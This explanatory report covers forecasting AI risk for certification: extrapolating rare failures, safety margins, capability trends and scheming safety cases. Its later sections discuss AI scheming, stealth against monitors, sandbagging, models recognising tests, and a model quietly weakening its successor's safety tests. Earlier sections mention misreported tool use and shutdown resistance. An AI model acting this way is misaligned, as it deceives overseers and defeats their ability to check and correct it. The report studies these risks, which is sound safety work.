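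If the line also describes the less risky messages, the average p is about 1.3 in a million, and the example gives:

| Messages | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | 74% |

At a million messages a leak is likely, although even the worst message would usually get a safe reply. The average p in the test would be only about an eighth of the average in deployment, because most of the risk lies in messages too rare to appear among 1,000. A certifier who accepts a 1% chance of a leak could allow about 7,500 conversations of one message each. That is about three weeks of the retailer's trial, or the first five and a half hours of the national launch.

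The forecast is sensitive to the few queries used to fit it. If the top message in 1,000 had p = 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast at a million messages would be about 0.0013, roughly fifty times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but chance still partly determines which extreme queries end up in a small test set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. The team computed p on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They then split the queries into test and deployment sets, used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, and compared the forecast with the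 actual worst query.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size changed the absolute risk very little. But a certifier multiplies small probabilities by millions of queries, so these errors could still matter. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by a factor of nearly five.

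The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that Jones and colleagues also tested. The baseline fits a log-normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, so it depends mostly on typical ones. The difference was larger for behaviour frequency, where the typical error was a factor of about six for the new method and several thousand for the baseline. For aggregate risk, with deployments of up to 500,000 simulated queries, the typical error was a factor of about 20 for the new method and 300 for the baseline.

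A smaller experiment measured something closer to the harm of interest. The team drew 100 or 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information in any wording. In some cases, a deployment query drew out the information more than half the time even though no test query had. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method without attackers. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The team acknowledge that answers to such questions may differ from what a model does when it has real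 tools.

A certifier would need an upper limit on the risk, not just a central forecast, because the method underestimates a third of the time. The published method doesn't supply one, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. They also expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because this means extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic scale. In the invented example, though, each further tenfold increase in queries adds noticeably to the risk, and their experiments covered at most three such increases.

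### Replaying real traffic

If misbehaviour is common enough to show up in a test, its rate can be estimated by counting, without extrapolation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method OpenAI uses before releasing a model. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the current model, cuts each off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then labels the replies, and the share with a given fault is the forecast of how often the new model will show that fault. After release, the same grader labels real replies, so the team can compare the actual rate with the forecast.

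*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports simulations for releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. In 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half between models, OpenAI could compare the simulation with its existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

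The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

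Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was a strong baseline. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the team's overall measure. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is still useful to a certifier, who worries mainly about large changes and cannot know beforehand which categories will have them.

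The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted them to the results. But these revised predictions were not available when OpenAI decided to release the model, and the March predictions were no more accurate overall than using the previous model's rates.

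The check covered only the second and third weeks after release, and a certificate may run for a year. Over longer periods with earlier models, the median category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI was changing system prompts and other settings during those periods, so shifting traffic may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a forecast that was accurate in week three may be wrong by month six.

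OpenAI already publishes such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies in ChatGPT, or 560 per million, could violate OpenAI's harassment policy before any other safeguard acts. The company calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

Sample size is the main obstacle to predicting serious harms. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the retailer's agent handled a million conversations a month and leaked an address in one of every 200,000, it would leak about 60 addresses a year. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does with replies. For now, the checks against real use cover fairly common misbehaviour,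 and Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of rare failures only against larger sets of generated queries.

### When future queries differ from the test

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same generator, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well the forecasts work when that assumption fails. Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions of worst-case risk on unseen queries, but their test was also easy. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, then randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 results to making the forecast and 70% to checking it. Nearly every unseen query was therefore a rewording of a request already in the test set, and the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test.

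Gradual changes in ordinary use may make forecasts only moderately less accurate. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent traffic to 2.44. This increase is surprisingly small, given that the conversations were at least a year old and came from users of much weaker models. An outside certifier without access to a developer's logs can therefore make a rough forecast from public data. But both datasets consist of people chatting with an assistant, and the team warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

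A new use of the system can be such a change. Extending the line fitted to the March messages would predict only the worst message of that kind, so the certifier needs a new sample for the staff's searches from month six.

Attackers cause a different problem because they search for queries that work instead of drawing them at random, and a small change in wording can be enough. Angell and colleagues found that Phi-4, one of their five models, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording with nearly the same meaning, the chance was 19%. The rewordings were not designed as attacks, but an attacker could try 25 of them and use the most effective one.

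The attacker's skill also changes the line. In one comparison by Jones and colleagues, queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher worst-query risk than those written by the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the risk rose faster with the number of queries. A certifier who fits the line to amateurs' attempts will probably underestimate the risk from experts.

Attackers can also reuse a query that works, as the fraudsters did in month eight. In the invented example, the worst message in a million has a 6.5% chance of causing a leak, but someone who sends it 50 times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one. If 1,000 of that month's million conversations contain the fraudsters' message, and it works half the time, the agent leaks 500 times, compared with a forecast from ordinary messages of between one and two leaks per million.

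A certifier can assess ordinary users and attackers separately, and OpenAI does something similar. Its GPT-5.5 evaluation replays ordinary traffic and also includes simulated attackers who probe, adapt and escalate over several turns, to measure how often the model withstands their attacks. To turn that rate into a probability of failure during the certification period, a certifier would also need to estimate how many people will attack and how skilled they will become. Past traffic is weak evidence for both.

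Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment. The developer would keep measuring p on live queries, refit the line as the highest values change, and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would detect a gradual rise in dangerous queries, possibly before the first harmful reply, but it would not warn of a trick that works the first time someone uses it.

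## Safety margins and forecasts of future capability

The methods described so far estimate how often a system does something it is able to do. For the most serious harms, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, developers rely largely on arguing that a model is not capable enough to add much to the risk. They set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards, and test whether a model has reached it. They test only at intervals and keep building more capable models in the meantime.

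To allow for capability growth between tests, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous. The developer makes this margin large enough to cover the growth it expects before the next test. If the current model is below the lower level and the growth estimate is right, no model will cross the dangerous level unnoticed.

### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

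Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" for several kinds of severe harm. A model reaches the level for cyber attacks when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. The alert thresholds described earlier are set slightly below these levels, and the company relies on them to cover whatever it builds before the next full assessment.

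In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold increase would mean a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. It also promised to design its early warning tests with enough of a buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing.

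Version 3.1, from April 2026, gives no such interval. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions of the model, it looks at general benchmarks and other characteristics after further training, and repeats the full assessment only if capabilities have grown enough to undermine the case for accepting the risk. This avoids weeks of work on trivial updates. But the framework doesn't state how long a gap between assessments the alert threshold has to cover, or how much growth the threshold allows for, so an outsider cannot check whether the margin is wide enough.

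When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the risk remains acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but a certifier who reads that a model is "below the alert threshold" has to find out whether the company has changed the threshold since the last test.

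According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyber capability, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the critical level. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published documents, quotes the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro as reporting the same result. The alert therefore came early, as intended. But once several models in a row have crossed the threshold, crossing it no longer helps the company estimate how much time is left before a model reaches the critical level.

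Gemini 3 Pro's scores on hard cyber tests don't show how far the model is from the critical level. It solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older set and none of the 13 in a newer one. The older set leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. On the newer set, a model that nearly solves every challenge would score zero, the same as one that cannot begin any of them.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biological and chemical risks, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Later analysis found that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark. Between the two assessments, Google DeepMind had revised its method to give more weight to expected real-world harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes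 sharper definitions that single out the most critical threats. The new method may well be better, but results from before and after the change do not form a single trend that a certifier could extend.

The company also allows for errors in the test. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. This protects against misjudging the present model, but it adds no margin for capability gains before the next test.

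Some thresholds are too vague to forecast, because nobody can estimate when a model will reach a level without a way to measure it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added "tracked capability levels" for less extreme harms. One of them covers models stealthy and aware enough of their circumstances that the company can't rule out their significantly undermining human control. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy organisation, welcomes these earlier levels but points out that it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached this one.

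### Anthropic and OpenAI

The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a sixfold buffer, according to the changelog in the 2026 version. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that had only just passed one test could grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed with confidence. It also lengthened the other limit on the interval between tests, from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Under the new policy, Anthropic could release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

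The current version, from July 2026, lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with both the access and the ability to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and one for automated research. Anthropic sets no numerical margin for any of them and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. In addition to its periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic must produce a new analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It therefore has to judge whether capability has grown significantly, whereas the earlier trigger was a fourfold increase in a measured quantity.

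The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels in each main area of risk. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test at every doubling of effective compute. The 2025 version instead ties testing to planned releases of frontier models, significant changes in how the company deploys existing ones, and updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. OpenAI also leaves some margin by acting before it is certain. For example, in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability as a precaution.

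All three developers have therefore moved away from fixed numerical intervals. They have some reason to, since a number based on little evidence can give false comfort. But later evidence can show that a sixfold buffer was too small, whereas a certifier who is told only that a model is "sufficiently far away" cannot check whether it was far enough.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who follow the code define measurable tiers of risk for the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm, including at least one tier that their models have not reached. They also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, and document the assumptions and methods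 behind the estimate. They can base the estimate on forecasting models, expert surveys or professional judgment.

The Code calls for margins that allow for capabilities emerging after the assessment, the assessment failing to bring out everything the model can do, and people bypassing the safeguards. It doesn't specify how large the margins should be. Developers choose when to run lighter tests, which they can tie to time, training computation, stages of development, the number of users, the computation available per task or the model's access to tools. They repeat the full assessment when the conditions that made the risk acceptable, including the margins, would no longer hold.

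METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write in response. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, offers the text as a template and does not endorse its thresholds. The imaginary developer runs light tests at every doubling of effective compute and, with some exceptions, fully reassesses its most capable models at least every six months. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The draft leaves a blank for the developer to explain why it chose these test points. To do so, the developer would need to estimate how fast capability grows.

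### Calculating the time to a threshold

The eight-hour tier uses the task time horizon, a measure that METR developed for general capability. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

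Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If that continues, the time left before a developer's best model reaches a threshold is

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 4 hours and the certifier considers 40 hours dangerous. That tenfold increase takes about 3.32 doublings. One METR estimate of the trend since 2019 is a doubling every 207 days, which puts the threshold about 688 days away. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024, which put the threshold about 435 and 296 days away. A one-year certificate that none of the developer's models will reach 40 hours therefore holds under the first two estimates. Under the third, a model reaches 40 hours more than two months before the certificate expires.

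The three estimates use much the same measurements and differ mainly in the year the trend starts. The long series includes years of slower growth in its average, and that slower growth may never return. The short series contains fewer models, so a few unusually strong ones can change the estimate considerably.

A certifier can also turn the formula round, to find how far below the threshold a model must be for a certificate to last until the next test:

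| Time until next test | 207-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 2.6× | 4.1× |
| 1 year | 3.4× | 6.9× | 17× |

With annual tests and a threshold of 40 hours, the alert threshold should be about 12 hours under the slowest estimate and 2 hours 20 minutes under the fastest. With tests every three months, the range narrows to roughly 20 to 29 hours, so the certifier depends much less on choosing the right trend.

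Errors in measuring the current level also matter. If a test finds a horizon of 4 hours when better prompting would have shown 8, the model is one doubling closer to the threshold than the test suggests. With a 131-day doubling time, it would reach the threshold in 304 days, so the one-year certificate fails under this estimate as well. It would fail even if the true horizon were only about 45% longer than measured. The certifier must also use the same success rate for the threshold and the current level, because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need even a 50% success rate.

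The formula assumes a constant doubling time, an assumption that is least reliable when the threshold concerns AI research itself. Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at double its expected rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the company's illustration, effective compute that would normally grow ninefold in a year grows 81-fold. If horizons began doubling twice as fast on the day the certifier signed, the 435 days would shrink to about 218. Google DeepMind defines one of its research levels by an acceleration that has already happened, so the company would learn it had reached that level only after its growth forecasts had started to fail.

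### Why the longest horizons are hard to measure

METR also can't currently tell reliably whether a model has reached the 40-hour threshold. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR needs tasks that a model often fails in order to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When a model completes nearly all the short tasks and most of the long ones, only a handful of tasks determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. One or two failures caused by a badly specified task can then move the estimate by many hours. If the crossing point is beyond the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because there are no results at those lengths.

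Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to produce. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a working week of skilled labour, and each task needs more than one person because people's times vary. Developers can release several models in the time it takes to build and check a set of these tasks.

A certifier using a 40-hour threshold therefore has to forecast from 16 hours, the highest level the tests can measure. Reaching 40 hours from there takes about 1.3 doublings, or 274 days at the slowest of the three rates and 118 at the fastest, so none of the estimates supports a one-year certificate issued at 16 hours. The certifier could instead set the threshold within the measurable range, but this would require stronger safeguards earlier than the danger alone might justify.

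### How past forecasts turned out

METR's figures allow a rough test of the three doubling times. In January 2026 it estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, at 320 minutes. A horizon of 16 hours is three times as long, and the formula gives 328, 208 or 141 days for that much growth. METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March, at most about 130 days after the release of Opus 4.5, so growth was slightly faster than even the fastest trend. The comparison is loose because 16 hours is at the edge of what METR can measure and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

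Cyber capability has also risen faster than a fitted trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest models were above the line it had fitted to earlier results. OpenAI first treated a model as High on its own scale of cyber capability in February 2026, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. A certificate issued in February on the assumption that Critical was more than a year away would have failed after seven months.

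Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute judges from recent benchmark results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

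Some capabilities improve too abruptly for a trend line to be much help in forecasting them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. A developer that tested every six months could have seen a score near zero on one test and 63% on the next. Scores near zero are little help in predicting when the rise will start, for the same reason that Gemini 3 Pro's zero out of 13 doesn't show how far it is from the critical level.

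Other forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and in 2020 it had none. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at just over 80% in May 2026, more than a year after his prediction, even though Anthropic has strong reasons to use Claude. Google DeepMind's cyber alert was also premature, though less so, because several models crossed it without reaching the critical level.

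The forecasts that overestimated the pace of progress mostly concerned what AI would do in the world, which also depends on regulation, reliability and people's willingness to change how they work. Those that underestimated it mostly concerned test scores. Capability thresholds are closer to test scores, so a certifier has more reason to worry about underestimating growth. Underestimating growth may also leave a dangerous model in use with safeguards meant for a weaker one, whereas overestimating it leads the developer to retest sooner than necessary or maintain safeguards it does not yet need. In the example, this favours planning around the 89-day doubling time, even for a certifier who thinks 131 days more likely.

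### Gains without retraining

So far, growth in capability has come from new models, which fall outside a certificate for one fixed model. The certificate must still allow for what people learn to do with that model after release, such as writing better prompts, connecting tools, building better scaffolding, fine-tuning it or letting it use more computation on each task.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many such improvements by estimating how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same gain on a benchmark. Most were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates come from published results on particular benchmarks, and an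 improvement that helps with one kind of task may do nothing for another.

More recent results suggest that extra computation and better scaffolding still produce gains. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, the model scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. With about 172 times as much computation per task, it scored 87.5%, which roughly halved its failures. Scaffolding made a larger difference to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard software for running models and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A certifier who had seen only the standard result would have concluded that the model could not solve more than a third of the benchmark.

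Anthropic's old sixfold buffer left a factor of 1.5 to spare after a fourfold increase between tests. An improvement worth a fivefold increase would be more than three times that margin, unless the tests already included it. Covering both a fourfold increase and one such improvement would require a 20-fold buffer, or an 80-fold buffer for an improvement at the upper end of the survey. Anthropic's separate limit on months of accumulated improvements addressed this by requiring a new assessment even if nobody had trained a larger model.

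The ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's illustration allows a rough conversion to time horizons. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about nine months of progress and a twentyfold gain about sixteen months. If horizons double every 131 days, the fivefold gain would lengthen a fixed model's horizon about fourfold, from 4 hours to 16, and the twentyfold gain would lengthen it about fourteenfold, to 56 hours. The tenfold margin below 40 hours would therefore cover one typical improvement but not one of the largest. The calculation assumes that an improvement measured on a benchmark carries over fully to long tasks, which will often be too pessimistic.

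The certifier can use a smaller safety margin if it tests the model with the best tools and scaffolding already available, because the margin then only has to cover later improvements. Google DeepMind tries to do this by assessing the systems that people are likely to build with a model as well as the model alone. It also says its evaluations need to be conservative because other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own testers do.

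The safety margin required also depends on who controls the model. If people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can limit fine-tuning and computation per task, and the certifier can make those limits conditions of the certificate. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can modify the model and run it for as long as they like. The margin then has to cover improvements that nobody has invented yet, and the developer cannot recall the copies if the margin turns out to be too small.

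## Arguments that a system cannot or will not cause harm

Staying below a capability threshold supports an inability argument, which is that the system is safe because it lacks the skill or access to cause the harm. If it has both, the developer can still argue from disposition, meaning that the system could cause the harm but will not. A certifier might approve the retailer's agent on either ground. The agent cannot leak another customer's records if the database never sends them to it. If the agent can read every record but has been trained to keep them private, the certificate depends on disposition.

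The argument that a system cannot cause harm can weaken as people find better prompts and tools for the same model, but a certifier can leave a margin for that. The argument that a system will not cause harm depends on its disposition, which is harder to quantify. The same model may behave well under one set of instructions and badly under another, so a single new situation can invalidate the argument without any earlier trend for a certifier to notice.

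Arguments from inability and from disposition also differ when a certification is renewed. If a developer's next model has the dangerous skill, the inability argument fails for that model and probably for all later ones, since later models will rarely be less capable. An argument from disposition can fail for one model and succeed for the next, because retraining can improve behaviour as well as worsen it.

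A system's inability to cause harm may last longer if engineers built it in than if testers only observed it. Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers could change how they train a model to limit what it can contribute to chemical or biological weapons. If the training data never included the dangerous material, the certifier has an explanation for the inability that doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. But that explanation no longer holds if someone later fine-tunes the model on that material or lets the model search for it online.

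### Google DeepMind's inability case

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability argument about scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. The company did not try to prove that the model has no such aims. It considered a model used inside the company and listed three things the model might sabotage: code, research and people's decisions.

Google DeepMind claims that a scheming model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It sets the stealth requirement this high by analogy with employees, because ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company.

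The other branch concerns what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do. The company ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from the scores that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. The stealth tests include tasks where the model has to hide what it has done or avoid detection by a monitor. Most of the awareness tests check whether the model notices that its own settings are preventing it from finishing a task.

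If severe harm requires both awareness and stealth, a system that lacks either ability is safe, so the argument holds until models have both. If a developer's models will have the necessary awareness in 6 months and the necessary stealth in 18, the argument holds for 18 months. But it may fail after 6 months if one of the abilities can be enough by itself.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that a model can scheme with only one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. A stealthy model with no awareness of its situation may find the information it needs in its prompt. A model that understands its situation but lacks stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that both abilities are missing, which is harder than showing that one is missing and would probably stop being true sooner.

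Later models have done better on some of these tests, but it is hard to tell how much closer they are to being dangerous. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. The company had not tied the tests to an explicit rule for accepting the risk, so a certifier who projected the trend forward would have no agreed score to compare it with.

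Even less evidence is available for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in the tests for misalignment and AI research, without details, and judged the model too inconsistent to have reached the levels of concern. Inconsistency offers weak protection when many copies of a model are running. A model that completes a covert task once in twenty attempts will sometimes succeed if staff give it thousands of opportunities, so safety then depends on someone noticing the failed attempts.

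### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months and published their findings in April 2026. They praised the clarity of the argument and Google DeepMind's decision to publish its tests. They could not establish whether the company had used the case for a real deployment decision or meant it as research, but they held it to the standard for a real decision and found important gaps.

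One gap in the case is the period it covers. Google DeepMind limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers call this boundary informal because no measurable criterion defines it, and they ask developers to justify the period. Even in four months, task time horizons would grow between 1.5-fold and 2.6-fold at the three doubling rates used earlier. Nobody has shown that stealth improves at the same pace as the length of software tasks models can complete, but the company is improving some of the skills that stealth requires because they make its products more useful. Planning helps a model find a route that overseers are not watching, and understanding what people believe helps it deceive them.

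The tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on the same problem with settings, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They think two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, which the reviewers treat as weak evidence against the company's claim. Overall, they find moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably do these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it still lacks the abilities when given tools, memory and permissions.

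A model that became good enough at stealth could also hide its ability from a stealth test, so its scores might stay low even after it had gained that ability. This is a serious problem for a forecast. The reviewers find no argument that this has not already happened, and no plan for detecting it when it does. Google DeepMind had itself listed deliberate underperformance among the weaknesses of its case.

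### Severe harm without much stealth

The high bar for stealth depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offer two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

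Knight Capital is the weaker example. The reviewers count an incident as severe if it causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight lost less than $500 million. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas most of Google DeepMind's paper is about scheming. The premise still fails, because a misaligned model could submit the same kind of faulty update and it would look like an honest mistake. CrowdStrike's update did its damage because it went out through a channel that reaches millions of machines and the usual checks failed.

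A model's inability to cause harm therefore depends partly on its surroundings. If a company lets the model change more important systems, or if the model's output grows faster than the staff who review it, the model needs less stealth to cause harm. It could then become dangerous during the certification period without any improvement in its abilities. Google DeepMind acknowledged that oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of employees, since models work faster and produce more than people can check, but it did not show why the remaining risk is acceptable.

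Some harms could also begin during the deployment period but appear only after it ends. The reviewers describe a model that helps maintain the company's safety tests and makes them slightly less sensitive. Months later, a more capable successor passes the weakened tests and causes damage. They rate the plausibility of such routes as low to moderate, and rising as companies give models more of this work. The older model's certificate would have held for the whole period, even though the model had undermined the evidence for the next certificate.

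Before the project began, Google DeepMind clarified its main claim, and near the end it could comment on a draft. The published review contains no reply from the company. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, not just Google DeepMind.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Google DeepMind's rules let the company argue from a model's disposition when it can no longer argue from the model's inability. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company considers a model acceptable if it has not reached any of the listed capability levels, because it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind can still accept a model that reaches the tracked level for misalignment if safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if the company judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

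The tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, and a model with more of both is better at recognising a test and adjusting its behaviour. Evidence about the model's disposition therefore becomes less reliable just as the certifier switches to relying on it.

Tests predict how a model will behave in deployment only if the model treats testing and deployment alike. Suppose a model misbehaves only in conversations it believes are real, and it recognises 990 of 1,000 tests as tests. Only the other ten are evidence of how it will behave after release. If all 1,000 tests were informative, a clean result would put the rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. With only ten informative tests, the bound is about 26%, and the certifier cannot tell which ten they were.

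If the model recognises every test, testing cannot rule out misbehaviour that occurs only outside tests. Suppose a certifier initially assigns a 90% chance that the model is sound, a 5% chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 5% chance that it misbehaves only when it does not detect a test. Enough clean tests would rule out open misbehaviour, but the chance of hidden misbehaviour would rise slightly, from 5% to 5.3%. Further clean tests would not change that figure.

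Evaluation awareness can also have the opposite effect on behaviour. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash coding jobs that included an opportunity for sabotage. In one job, the model reviewed a series of changes, including an upgrade to the system used to detect scheming. To simulate misalignment, some prompts gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models.

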